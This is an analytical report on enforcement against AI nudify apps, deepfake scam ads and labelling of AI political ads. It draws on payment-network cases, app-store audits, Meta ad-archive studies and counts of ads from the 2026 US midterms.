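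The payment companies and platforms generally acted after a reporter alerted them. A PayPal account disappeared after Bellingcat asked about it, as the Stripe account had. Shopify, which hosts online shops, disabled a shop used as a front. Patreon, a subscription platform, suspended an account and said it had "zero tolerance" for such pages. G2A, a video game marketplace, suspended the sellers and said it had reported them to the authorities.

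PayPal's experience suggests that services can get around payment bans. CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* reports that PayPal told *60 Minutes* it had banned one of the most popular services a year earlier and closed the accounts of its front shops when it found them. According to CBS News, the service often created new ones.

### Does the spam finding carry over?

I think the banking bottleneck that limited spam shops applies only in part to nudify operators, mainly because of front shops. The spam bottleneck existed because few banks would knowingly take the business, and most spam shops told their banks what they were selling. Some 85% of the pharmacy purchases in *Click Trajectories* carried the correct category code for a drugstore, which the paper suggests was partly because Visa imposed heavy fines for false codes. A nudify operator with a front shop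 needs only a bank that hasn't noticed what it sells, and there are thousands of those. An account opened under false pretences may also come with normal fees and no money held back, so the operator loses less when the account is closed.

This makes enforcement more laborious. Someone has to go through the checkout on every important site, work out who is processing the payment, report it, and start again when a new front appears. The software maker did this work because it had sales to protect, but a teenager whose classmate has made a fake nude of her can't realistically do it. Reporters have done some of it, and in 2025, according to Ding and colleagues, 47 US attorneys general asked the big payment firms to find and remove such sellers themselves. The card networks can't see what a merchant sells, but they could find out by paying for regular test purchases, at trivial cost.

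Sellers can avoid card networks by taking cryptocurrency, but spam shops rarely did. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which a large online pharmacy received over 95% of its revenue through card networks. ISD's scan found references to cryptocurrency on 24 of the 181 sites, which ISD considers an undercount. Still, operators wouldn't put a card form in front of a cryptocurrency payment if their customers were happy to pay in cryptocurrency. When a customer uses the card form, some firm has to accept the card and supply the cryptocurrency. That firm has an acquirer too, so card networks keep some leverage if they can persuade the firm to check where the money goes.

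Telegram, a messaging app, has an in-app currency called Stars, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. ISD found that most Telegram bots that make fake nudes accepted Stars, as did at least four of the 28 sites it examined closely. Apple and Google can see that someone bought Stars, which is lawful, but not what the person spent them on. They could stop selling Stars altogether, but that would hurt everyone who uses them legitimately. Telegram is much better placed to act, since it runs both the currency and the platform that hosts the bots.

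Payment rules cannot reach people who run free, open-weight models at home, because they pay nobody. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, ISD found people who make fake nudes of strangers on request, some of them for the admiration of other users. Cutting off payments could still shrink the commercial trade, which matters because its customers need no skill, only a photo and a few dollars. The free images that commercial sites offer as advertising would probably disappear too if the paid business did.

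## Tests of the app stores

Nudify tools also come as apps, which Apple's and Google's reviewers can test before anyone downloads them. Since January 2026, outside researchers have run the same test by searching the stores, installing the apps they find and checking whether they will undress the person in a photo.

### Searching for nudify apps

For its January 2026 report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results. It then tested dozens more apps from a list shared by CNBC. All the test photos were AI-generated images of fictional women. If an app edited images or made videos, the researchers uploaded an image of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they asked it to put her face on a nude body.

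The researchers found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could alter an image of a woman to show her nude or in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The number that could make a fake nude is probably smaller. The researchers used only free features. If an app had none, they judged it by the templates on its home screen, so they may have missed paid apps whose home screens showed less.

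Some developers seem to have been careless rather than malicious. One app showed a blurred picture with an adult-content warning, then offered to remove the blur with a tap, so its software could already recognise nudity. The developer, a Polish company, agreed that the app should not behave that way and said it had released a stricter Android version the same day.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers, though the Tech Transparency Project counted 27 removals. Google removed 31. Each company removed a little over half of the apps on its list. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that two of the apps Apple removed returned to the store after their developers fixed the problems.

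The January test doesn't measure how well app review works, because outsiders don't know how many nudify apps the reviewers rejected. Google would have caught half of them if it had rejected another 55, and 99% if it had rejected another 5,445.

### Search results, suggestions and store ads

In April the Tech Transparency Project searched both app stores from new accounts, using seven terms that included "undress", "face swap" and "adult AI", and tested the first ten apps for each term, including ads. The searches returned 46 different apps on Apple's store and 49 on Google Play. Of these, 18 on Apple's store (39%) and 20 on Google Play (41%) could show a woman nude or scantily clad. The share among all photo apps is presumably much lower, because these search terms were likely to turn up such apps.

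In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an ad for one of these apps. In two searches, Google Play showed a row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. One offered paying users a template with instructions to upload a photo of a real person and have the AI undress them. Google bans apps that claim to do this, and the violation was visible on the app's screen. Search suggestions led to more of these apps, nine on Apple's store and two on Google's, although Apple suggested nothing for "nudify".

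After the project and Bloomberg News sent their findings to the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Apple declined to comment. A Google spokesman said that the company investigates and acts when people report violations. That is consistent with the removals but doesn't explain how the apps got into the store.

The project also retested three apps that had produced nudity in January and were still on Google Play. All three now blocked nude images, though they still put the woman in a bikini. Outside pressure can evidently get developers to add filters as well as get apps removed. The project didn't report whether the removed apps came back under other names.

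### What the download and revenue totals mean

The newest count is the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), from October. Researchers set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two on each store, one with parental controls and one without. They searched for 14 terms, tested the first 15 results for each, and reached 135 different apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that parental controls cut the number of apps from 61 to 24 on Apple's store, while on Google Play the account with controls reached 51 apps and the one without reached 47. The controls rely on age ratings, so they miss any app whose developer has described it as milder than it is.

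| Test in 2026 | Apps counted | Downloads | Lifetime revenue | Removed by Apple | Removed by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | 28 | 31 |
| April | 18 on Apple's store, 20 on Google Play | 483 million | $122 million | 15 | 7 |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 25 | 6 |

The download and revenue figures come from AppMagic, an app analytics firm. The apps in the April test had fewer downloads than those in January's but more revenue, because the two tests covered different apps. January's list came partly from CNBC, while April's came from seven searches run after Apple and Google had removed dozens of apps. The totals cover each app's whole lifetime, so one popular app can shift them a lot. They shouldn't be added together or read as a trend.

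The totals also include every download and purchase, whatever the customer wanted the app for. The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and apps that could add a bikini counted, so the list probably includes mainstream editors. Apple disputed the nudify label for some of the apps, and the project didn't say how many could produce full nudity. The October apps earned about 71 cents per download, compared with 17 cents for the January apps. The $3.9 billion is clearly not what people spend on fake nudes, given that Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated $36 million a year for nudify websites.

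The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may not have been more vigilant because they earn money from nudify apps. The stores keep up to 30% of in-app purchases, so the January apps earned Apple and Google at most about $35 million between them over several years. That seems too little for companies of their size to protect deliberately. More likely reasons are the cost of repeatedly testing every photo and video editor by hand and the risk of driving away popular editors, which earn the stores far more than nudify apps do.

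### Face-swap apps and the dual-use problem

The most careful test covered apps not marketed as nudify tools. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, excluding ads. They could not use 265 of them, which left 155. Some of the unusable apps had disappeared from the store or didn't work, and many couldn't put a face from one photo onto a body in another.

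The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown, acted as users with no technical skill. They tried to swap a clothed person's face onto a nude body, and paid if the app required it. Earlier work had found that nudity detectors perform unevenly across sex and skin tone, so the researchers used four pairs of AI-generated images, showing a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman. When an app failed with a vague error, they tried again with clothed pictures only. If that worked, they counted the first failure as a block; if not, they dropped the app.

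Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) made all four nude swaps, 30 blocked all four, and 16 blocked some. In eight of those 16, the filter failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. Some apps showed a warning against explicit material and then made the image anyway. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 61 charged users before they could swap a face. This suggests that the Tech Transparency Project could miss many unsafe apps because it uses only free features.

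None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned making nudes. The apps are dual-use, because software that puts a friend's face on a film star will also put it on a nude body if the user supplies the picture. A developer can truthfully describe such an app as a toy for making friends laugh, and a reviewer who reads the description and tries the app with ordinary photos will find nothing wrong. Google's ban on apps that claim to undress people doesn't cover them, because they make no such claim.

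Daffalla and colleagues checked whether they could predict the test results from other information about the apps. The 38 apps whose terms of service required users to get the consent of people in the pictures were no more likely than the others to have a filter. An app's popularity, privacy policy and advertised uses did not predict the result either. The researchers recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of AI image apps with AI-generated nudes, and that lawmakers protect people who do this work in good faith from prosecution.

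Most of the apps were in a position to prevent the problem. According to their privacy policies, 81 processed faces on remote servers and only 17 on the phone. A developer whose server handles every picture can check each one for nudity before making the swap, and 30 apps blocked every attempt, so filtering is feasible. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

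Face-swap apps arguably deserve more lenient treatment than nudify tools, because the user has to find a nude picture first and could, with patience, do the same thing in an ordinary photo editor. But the app takes seconds and requires no skill, which makes it useful to a teenager with a grudge. The study measured what the apps allow, not how often people misuse them. The developers' servers may hold data on misuse, but the researchers had no access to them.

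On Apple's store, 80% of the apps made every nude swap, compared with 59% on Google Play, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that one reason may be Google's rule that generative AI apps must block forbidden content, for which Apple had no equivalent at the time. That is plausible, but they used a single search term, which may have returned different kinds of apps in the two stores.

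### Apple's new rules and apps that change after review

Apple announced tighter rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the test with teenagers' accounts. According to Rechsteiner (2026), *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, on the Swiss site macprime, guideline 1.2 now explicitly requires apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Under a new guideline, 2.5.19, Apple can expel developers from its developer program if their apps hide a function during review and switch it on after approval. If written rules explain the gap between the stores, a repeat of the face-swap study should find a narrower gap.

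Apple told the Tech Transparency Project that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. Google said it had suspended violating apps and restricted related search terms. Both stores blocked the teenagers' accounts from searching for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the researchers found the 135 apps by searching for other words.

EconoTimes reports that Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six by 28 September, about two weeks before the request for comment. Unless the project had shared its list earlier, the stores may have found some of them on their own. The apps kept working on the test phones after the stores removed them, so removal stops new customers from getting the apps but doesn't stop existing customers from using them.

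The stores have more trouble with apps that hide their functions than with face-swap apps. In November, WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and websites (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). Many of the apps were presented as everyday services, such as language tutors or workout coaches, but showed some users a tool for making sexual deepfakes. Apple replied that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers had swapped in the pornographic content afterwards (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Apple removed 19 apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

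Apple's defence is partly reasonable. A reviewer who properly tests an unfiltered face-swap app will find the problem on the first day, but no test before launch can find a feature that the developer adds later. Tsai, a software developer, argues that app review cannot defend against this tactic, and points out that Apple responded by strengthening guidelines that already banned it. Testing after launch should work better if the testers look like ordinary customers. Google says it tests apps repeatedly after launch, yet the network also had apps on Google Play.

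The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. Outside researchers connected the apps by taking apart their code. Apple and Google hold the developers' account and payment records, which the researchers lack, and could use them to look for links between accounts before anyone complained.

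## Ad archives: deepfake scams and ads for nudify tools

Researchers who study ads have an advantage over those who study apps because Meta publishes records of the ads it runs. They have used these records to look for scam ads that use faked public figures and ads for nudify tools, both of which Meta bans.

### The 63 scam advertisers

The Tech Transparency Project found the fake stimulus ad by starting with the biggest spenders. Its researchers downloaded Meta's lists of US advertisers on social issues, elections or politics for four periods that ended on 1 July 2025 and lasted 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. They examined the advertisers on the first 15 pages of each list, and called an advertiser a scam if it met at least two of five criteria:

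- Its ads offered government benefits that news reports or fact-checkers had identified as fake.
- Its ads used tactics that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, lists as signs of a scam, such as pressure to act before a deadline.
- Several people had told the Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about companies, that it had scammed them.
- Its ads resembled those of a scam network that the project had described with the news organisation ProPublica in October 2024.
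- Meta had removed some of its ads for deceptive business practices.

The 63 advertisers that qualified had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million over their whole time on Meta. At least 45 of them spent more than $18 million in total during the 90-day period. One was the biggest US political advertiser on Meta in the 30 days to 1 July. It offered a free hat, and people who paid the packaging fee also signed up for a membership that renewed every month.

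The $49 million includes some advertisers that sold investment newsletters or merchandise without any faked video. Many of the ads showed faked videos of Trump, Elon Musk or prominent Democrats, but the project didn't count how many. As a measure of scams, the total is surely too low, because the sample left out small spenders and every scam that ran as an ordinary commercial ad. The sample's last criterion also favours advertisers that Meta had already caught at least once.

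Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, yet 30 of them were still advertising on 30 September 2025. It disabled 35 accounts, six of them only after each had spent more than $1 million.

### Following an ad from launch to removal

The fake stimulus ad used footage of Trump's speech on 2 April 2025 but changed his words. It ran in April and May in more than 20 states, without the AI disclosure label that Meta's rules require. Meta marked it as removed for deceptive practices but gave no date. The account spent $141,368 in 90 days and has since disappeared.

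The records are fuller for a page called Senior Health Daily USA, which opened on 26 May 2025. By 1 July it had spent $637,908 over 30 days, making it the fifth-biggest political spender, ahead of the bank JPMorgan Chase. That month it ran an ad with an image of Trump and a voice promising a new spending card to people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The ad led to an online chat. Whatever the researchers typed, the chat told them they qualified and gave them a phone number to call within minutes.

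The page ran 59 identical copies of this ad. Meta removed more than three quarters of them but left the rest up. A new batch ran in August. By the time the project published its findings, the page had spent more than $1.3 million.

Meta told *The New York Times* that it enforces its rules vigorously and that scammers constantly change their tactics to avoid detection. Changing tactics may explain why the first copy got through, but not why Meta left up identical copies of an ad it had already judged to be a scam. Two dozen other advertisers named the same organisation as their payer in the disclaimers Meta requires.

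### Why a fake celebrity can survive review

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on content, gave part of the explanation in a 2025 ruling, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*. The case concerns a video posted on Facebook in September 2024, in which an AI imitation of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário claimed that people could earn more from an online game than from jobs such as teaching or driving a bus. The sound didn't match his lips, and the link led to a different game.

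Someone had paid to promote the post as an ad. Meta eventually disabled the ad but left the post up, because disabling an ad did not trigger a check of the underlying post. The post drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 user reports. No human reviewed the report in this case or the later appeal, and Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case.

The Board found that most of Meta's reviewers had no power to remove such a post, because only specialist teams could enforce the ban on impersonating a famous person to defraud people. Meta said those teams had to check whether the celebrity had really endorsed the product, and that ordinary reviewers in different regions might disagree about what counts as a fake persona. The Board replied that real celebrities usually have other protection, such as contacts at Meta. It thought Meta was probably letting through large amounts of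 scam content to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements.

This is the trade-off in the blocking formula, where genuine endorsements are the honest ads. A platform can reduce the harm of wrongly blocking an endorsement by making the block easy to reverse, and a famous footballer's agent can reach Meta more easily than a pensioner who has lost money to a scam.

The Board recommended that Meta give ordinary reviewers a list of signs of fakery, such as audio that doesn't match the speaker's lips. Meta said in a reply updated in August 2025 that it was "assessing the feasibility" of changes and building tools to help reviewers match faces. One case can't show how often fake endorsements stay up, but the limit on reviewers applied to all such endorsements.

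### Counting ads for nudify tools

Ads for nudify tools are harder to count, because in the United States Meta removes them from its archive when they stop running. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to name who paid for each ad and to keep a record of it for a year after it last appeared, so researchers can count many more of these ads in European records.

Indicator had found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta by late 2025. ISD found that identical ads for one tool were posted over 600 times to UK users between April and July that year. The pages that placed such ads had stock or AI-generated profile pictures and shared the same text. Meta removed some of the ads, but others appear to have run for several months.

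Midway through this period, in June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind one group of nudify apps to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms. The lawsuit followed a CBS News investigation into the ads. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) accuses the company of repeatedly getting around ad review after Meta had removed its ads. It also describes new software that detects ads for nudify tools even when they contain no nudity, and finds copies of removed ads. Meta had broken up four networks of accounts behind such ads since January, and had passed more than 3,800 web addresses to other technology companies since March.

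According to Particle.news, a news aggregator and so a weak source, Meta's complaint attributes more than 87,000 ads to that one company, placed through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages. By the time Meta sued, Indicator had found just over ten thousand ads for all nudify tools combined. Meta's figure may cover a longer period or include ads that it removed quickly, but outsiders had evidently seen only a small share of the ads.

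### What followed the lawsuit

Meta's countermeasures did not end the ads for nudify tools. Within months of Meta's announcement, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a US group that researches disinformation, found over 4,000 new ones. Indicator then reported over 1,000 more, most of them placed after the announcement. From 10 September it found another 9,156, for 11 tools. At least 13,000 of the ads it counted in 2025 therefore ran after the announcement. These counts don't prove that the ads increased, because Indicator may have become better at searching.

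An audit by Indicator in September 2026 found 11,336 more ads since February. Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of them and taken no action on 1,616. More damagingly, 5,909 of the ads (52%) were for websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking an ad against a list of known offenders doesn't take the judgement needed to decide whether a photo editor is really a nudify tool, and Meta had said in 2025 that it blocked links to such sites. Meta again told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics.

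Some of the ads came through Meta's own business partners. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese firms that want foreign customers buy nearly all their Meta ads through eleven agencies that Meta has chosen. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026) used the EU's payer records to trace ads to one of these agencies, GatherOne. The project found 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne as advertiser and payer and had run 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps. Of these pages, 43 had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that, in the researchers' tests, could undress women or put them in pornographic videos.

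The 7,600 figure is probably an undercount, because the researchers tested only free features and some of the apps were no longer in the stores. The payer's name doesn't prove that GatherOne's staff knew what the apps did. The project cites Reuters' reporting that the main agencies can share their accounts with smaller ones. A Reuters reporter submitted obvious financial scam ads to several of the smaller agencies, including one associated with GatherOne, and the agencies approved them.

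Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages, and at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. In January 2026, GatherOne received four performance awards at a Meta event for agencies. After the project published its findings, GatherOne said it had suspended new account applications for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.

The arrangement gives Meta power much like Mastercard's, since it could control thousands of Chinese advertisers by fining eleven agencies. Meta told Bloomberg that advertisers who break its rules risk financial penalties, but it didn't say whether GatherOne had paid any.

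### What an ad archive can't show

Meta also controls the contents of the records. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) describes more than 300 ads, most of them for AI apps. Within hours of hearing from the project, Meta removed about 150 that were still visible. It also changed the records of more than a hundred others that it had removed earlier. Until then, those records had listed only breaches of its rules on adult content, so anyone using the archive to count violations against children would have missed the ads.

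The number of ads is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that these ads reached more than 29,000 people in total, while the fake stimulus ad alone reached over a million. Meta did not tell the project how many people the 300 ads reached worldwide.

The archive leaves out ads that Meta rejected in review, so Indicator's 85.7% is the share of published ads that Meta later removed, not the share of bad ads that it caught.

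### Submitting bad ads on purpose

Researchers can measure the failure rate of ad review by writing and submitting ads that break the platform's rules. They schedule the ads for a later date, record the share that the platform approves, and cancel them before anyone sees them.

Several of these tests have used synthetic images. In early 2024 the Tech Transparency Project made ads with Meta's AI image tool and left Meta's AI logo on the pictures. Facebook approved the ads, then approved them twice more within a week. *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* reports a May 2024 test by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses. Ekō wrote 22 ads that included calls to kill Indian Muslims, each with an AI-generated picture. Meta approved ads from the series during the days before the vote when Indian law forbids election advertising.

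The latest test with synthetic images, and the only one with figures for two platforms, came just before Germany's election in February 2025, when Ekō submitted ten ads to Meta and X. heise online's *Before the election* describes AI-generated pictures of burning synagogues and the inside of a gas chamber. The Algemeiner's *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* reports that X approved all ten and Meta approved five. Meta rejected the other five because they might count as political ads, not because of hate speech.

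Two similar tests used false claims about elections and were not designed to test synthetic media. Fortune (2024) describes one by the campaign group Global Witness in the United States, and Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes the other.

| Test | Rule-breaking ads | Approved by Meta | Approved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2024 | 8 | 1 | TikTok 4, YouTube 4 |
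| Germany, February 2025 (AI images) | 10 | 5 | X 10 |
| Brazil, August 2026 | 14 | 8 | not tested |

Amnesty also submitted a neutral ad with no false claims. Facebook stopped it and six of the false ads because the account had not confirmed its identity, as political advertisers must. So the German and Brazilian tests give no sign that Meta rejected any ad for its content, although we don't know what its reviewers would have done if the accounts had been verified. An identity check is useful against foreign interference, but it didn't stop the 63 scam advertisers, who had run ads in the political category for months or years.

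Approval also doesn't guarantee that an ad will run. YouTube approved four of the eight US ads but published none of them. TikTok said it had approved its four by mistake at the first stage of moderation and that they never ran. Global Witness had withdrawn them before a later check could catch them.

The samples are also small. Even if Ekō's ten German ads were a random sample of hateful ads, five approvals would fit a true approval rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Results don't carry over from one country to another. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S.* reports that in 2022 YouTube rejected every test ad in the United States and banned the researchers' channel, but approved every one in a parallel test in Brazil.

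Google's ad review has had less scrutiny than Meta's. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* describes deceptive ads, including fake virus warnings, that got past Google, but the research did not focus specifically on synthetic media.

None of these planted-ad tests used a faked politician offering money or an ad for a nudify tool, so the failure rate for both is still unmeasured. Researchers could measure it with a few hundred test ads, some from new accounts and some from verified ones. They would need to use AI-generated people in the nudify ads and get public figures' permission for the fake endorsements.

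## Political deepfake ads in the United States: labels and counts

Meta can remove an ad as fraud if a scammer uses a fake Donald Trump to promise people a spending card. But a campaign's fake video of its opponent is usually lawful in the United States, and the big ad networks accept it. They require the advertiser to declare that the content is synthetic, then add an AI disclosure label. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first serious test of this arrangement, because campaigns had spent almost nothing on AI ads in 2024.

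### What advertisers have to declare

Under the rule Meta announced in November 2023, advertisers must declare a political ad if it contains a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. They must also declare ads that show realistic people who don't exist, realistic events that didn't happen, or altered footage of real events. Cropping, colour correction and similar edits are exempt unless they matter to the ad's claim. The rule applies to any digital method, including manual editing.

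Meta then adds a notice to the ad and to its entry in the Ad Library. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes the notice in the archives as a small grey line that read "digitally created". Meta rejects an ad if it learns that the advertiser failed to make the declaration, and may penalise advertisers who do this repeatedly.

Google's rule also dates from November 2023. It applies to election advertisers whose identity Google has verified, and it covers synthetic content that misrepresents real or realistic-looking people or events. Since July 2024, advertisers have ticked a box in the campaign's settings, and Google has generated the notice for some formats, including ads that run before or during YouTube videos. In other formats, the advertiser must put a clear notice in the ad. Google warns advertisers at least seven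 days before suspending their accounts over the rule. Google's category of election ads is narrower than Meta's because it excludes issue ads that feature no candidate, officeholder, party or ballot measure.

TikTok banned paid political ads in 2019. X, then called Twitter, did the same that year but began accepting them again in 2023. Its main safeguard has been a ban on deceptive synthetic media likely to cause harm, in ordinary posts as well as ads. X approved all ten of the hateful AI-illustrated ads that Ekō submitted before the German election, which gives little reason for confidence in that safeguard.

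### Television stations have less power

Section 315 of the Communications Act, the main US broadcasting law, forbids television stations to censor an ad from a legally qualified candidate. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations are therefore immune from defamation claims over what candidates say in such ads. A station has to run a deepfake of a candidate's opponent if the candidate's campaign buys airtime for it.

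This protection doesn't extend to ads from outside groups, such as political action committees. A station may refuse these ads, and it can be liable if it airs one that defames someone. Outside groups pay for much of the advertising in close races. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, puts their share of ad spending between 28 September and 11 October at 77% in the Texas Senate race and 82% in Ohio's. Stations were therefore free to reject much of what they aired. But a group that one station rejects can go to a competitor in the same city, and the first station loses the sale.

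The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, proposed in 2024 that stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. As of September 2026, no federal rule yet required labels on such ads.

### One ad from the Texas Senate race

The Republican candidate in Texas was the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, and the Democrat was James Talarico. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes a Paxton ad in which Talarico sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. In the ad, Talarico says that God was nonbinary and created six genders, and by the end he is drawing his own face, with a crown, in crayon on an open Bible. A notice that AI generated some of the video appears at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds in.

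Reporters disagree about how much of the ad is false. According to Dale Leal, it puts Talarico's real remarks in an invented scene. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, calls the monologue fabricated. Talarico said, "They are lying about a candidate in this race," and added that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation.

This disagreement doesn't matter under Meta's rule. Talarico never drew on that Bible, so the ad shows a real person doing something he did not do, and the campaign would have to declare it even if every word were his. Google's rule also requires a declaration. Under either rule, the ad can run once the campaign has declared it.

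The campaign also posted the video on its own X account, where rules for paid ads don't apply. TikTok's ban would block a paid version but wouldn't stop a supporter from uploading the clip. A television station would have to air the ad if Paxton's campaign bought the time, but it could refuse the same video from an outside group.

A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and publish it within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. For this election that period began on 4 October, so the law did not cover anything the campaign showed only before then. For later showings, Paxton's lawyers could cite the notice and the absurd scene as evidence that nobody meant to deceive, and a prosecutor could answer that many viewers stop watching before the 20-second mark. The dispute would probably continue past the election.

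### How many AI ads there were

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count in May 2026 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Its researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for deepfakes. The September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), describes an extra step, in which staff flagged ads that seemed to contain AI visuals and the team confirmed them. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, a firm that tracks advertising.

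| Count published or ending | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

The October details come from Rogelberg and from Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter, with 90% of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups, but did not give the method. The total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which is consistent with the "less than $50,000" that Wesleyan found for 2024, so the total is probably an update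 of the same count.

That ratio is the least reliable number here. Wesleyan called its May count a new line of analysis and had only just begun checking ads one by one, so the 2024 search was presumably less thorough. Better searching also explains some of the growth during 2026. But 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the start of April, so the use of AI was clearly growing too.

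Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI ads because party leaders have backed the technology. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's own use of AI images has made the practice seem normal.

The $137 million spent on AI ads was under 1.4% of all political ad spending, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion by late October.

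### What the missing disclaimers mean

Many of the 73% of ads without a disclaimer broke no rule, so that figure is not a rate of rule-breaking. Greenwood reports that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, and most state laws cover only deceptive content. Rogelberg notes that some campaigns used AI for things like a handshake that would once have come from stock footage. Meta requires a declaration if the people shaking hands look real but don't exist, though most state laws require nothing.

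The sample is also skewed toward ads with disclaimers, because a disclaimer is one of the ways Wesleyan finds AI ads. Wesleyan may miss subtle AI ads that have no disclaimer, so the true share of AI ads with a disclaimer is probably below 27%.

The share of ads with a disclaimer does seem to be falling, and it is lower still among newer ads. The September count implies about 51 ads with a disclaimer and the October count about 59, so only eight or nine of the 56 ads that Wesleyan added in between had one, or roughly one in six. In September, the 69% of ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending.

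### How much of the money went to television

Wesleyan's $137 million total for AI ads combines broadcast television, connected television (streaming on a TV set) and digital ads, without a breakdown. AdImpact projected that 48% of all political ad spending in the 2026 cycle would go to broadcast television and 23% to connected television. If spending on AI ads followed the same mix, roughly $66 million went to broadcast stations, where neither Google's nor Meta's rule applies, and about $32 million to connected television.

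Platform rules cover part of the connected television share. Wesleyan's definition includes YouTube watched on a smart TV, where Google's rule applies, and services such as Hulu, where it doesn't. Cable television would add to the amount those rules don't cover.

At least half of the money behind the AI ads in Wesleyan's October count probably went to places where the platforms' labelling rules had no effect. AI ads might not follow the general mix, because they are cheap to make and could appeal most to small campaigns that advertise only online. But more than $600,000 was spent on the average ad in the count, which is a lot for an online ad from a small campaign.

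### Why outsiders can't check the declarations

Even on Meta and Google, researchers have no good way to tell how many advertisers obey the rule. Brennen and colleagues tried to find out while building an archive of AI use in the 2024 election. They worked with the main US association of political consultants and invited public submissions, but received very little from the consultants. So they searched the political ads in Meta's and Google's archives by hand for the grey line.

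Brennen and colleagues also tried exporting the data to search it by keyword. The export left out the AI labels, even though both companies collect that information. A spreadsheet of political ads from Facebook had no column for AI. The researchers recommended adding a yes-or-no field for synthetic content to the exported data. The project collected 71 examples of AI use from all sources.

There is no sign that the companies have added an automatic search. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), published around the time of the midterms, still attributes the small samples in earlier research to the lack of one. It also calls for a central collection of the platforms' AI data. But it cites Brennen and colleagues for the point about search and doesn't report any new test of the archives.

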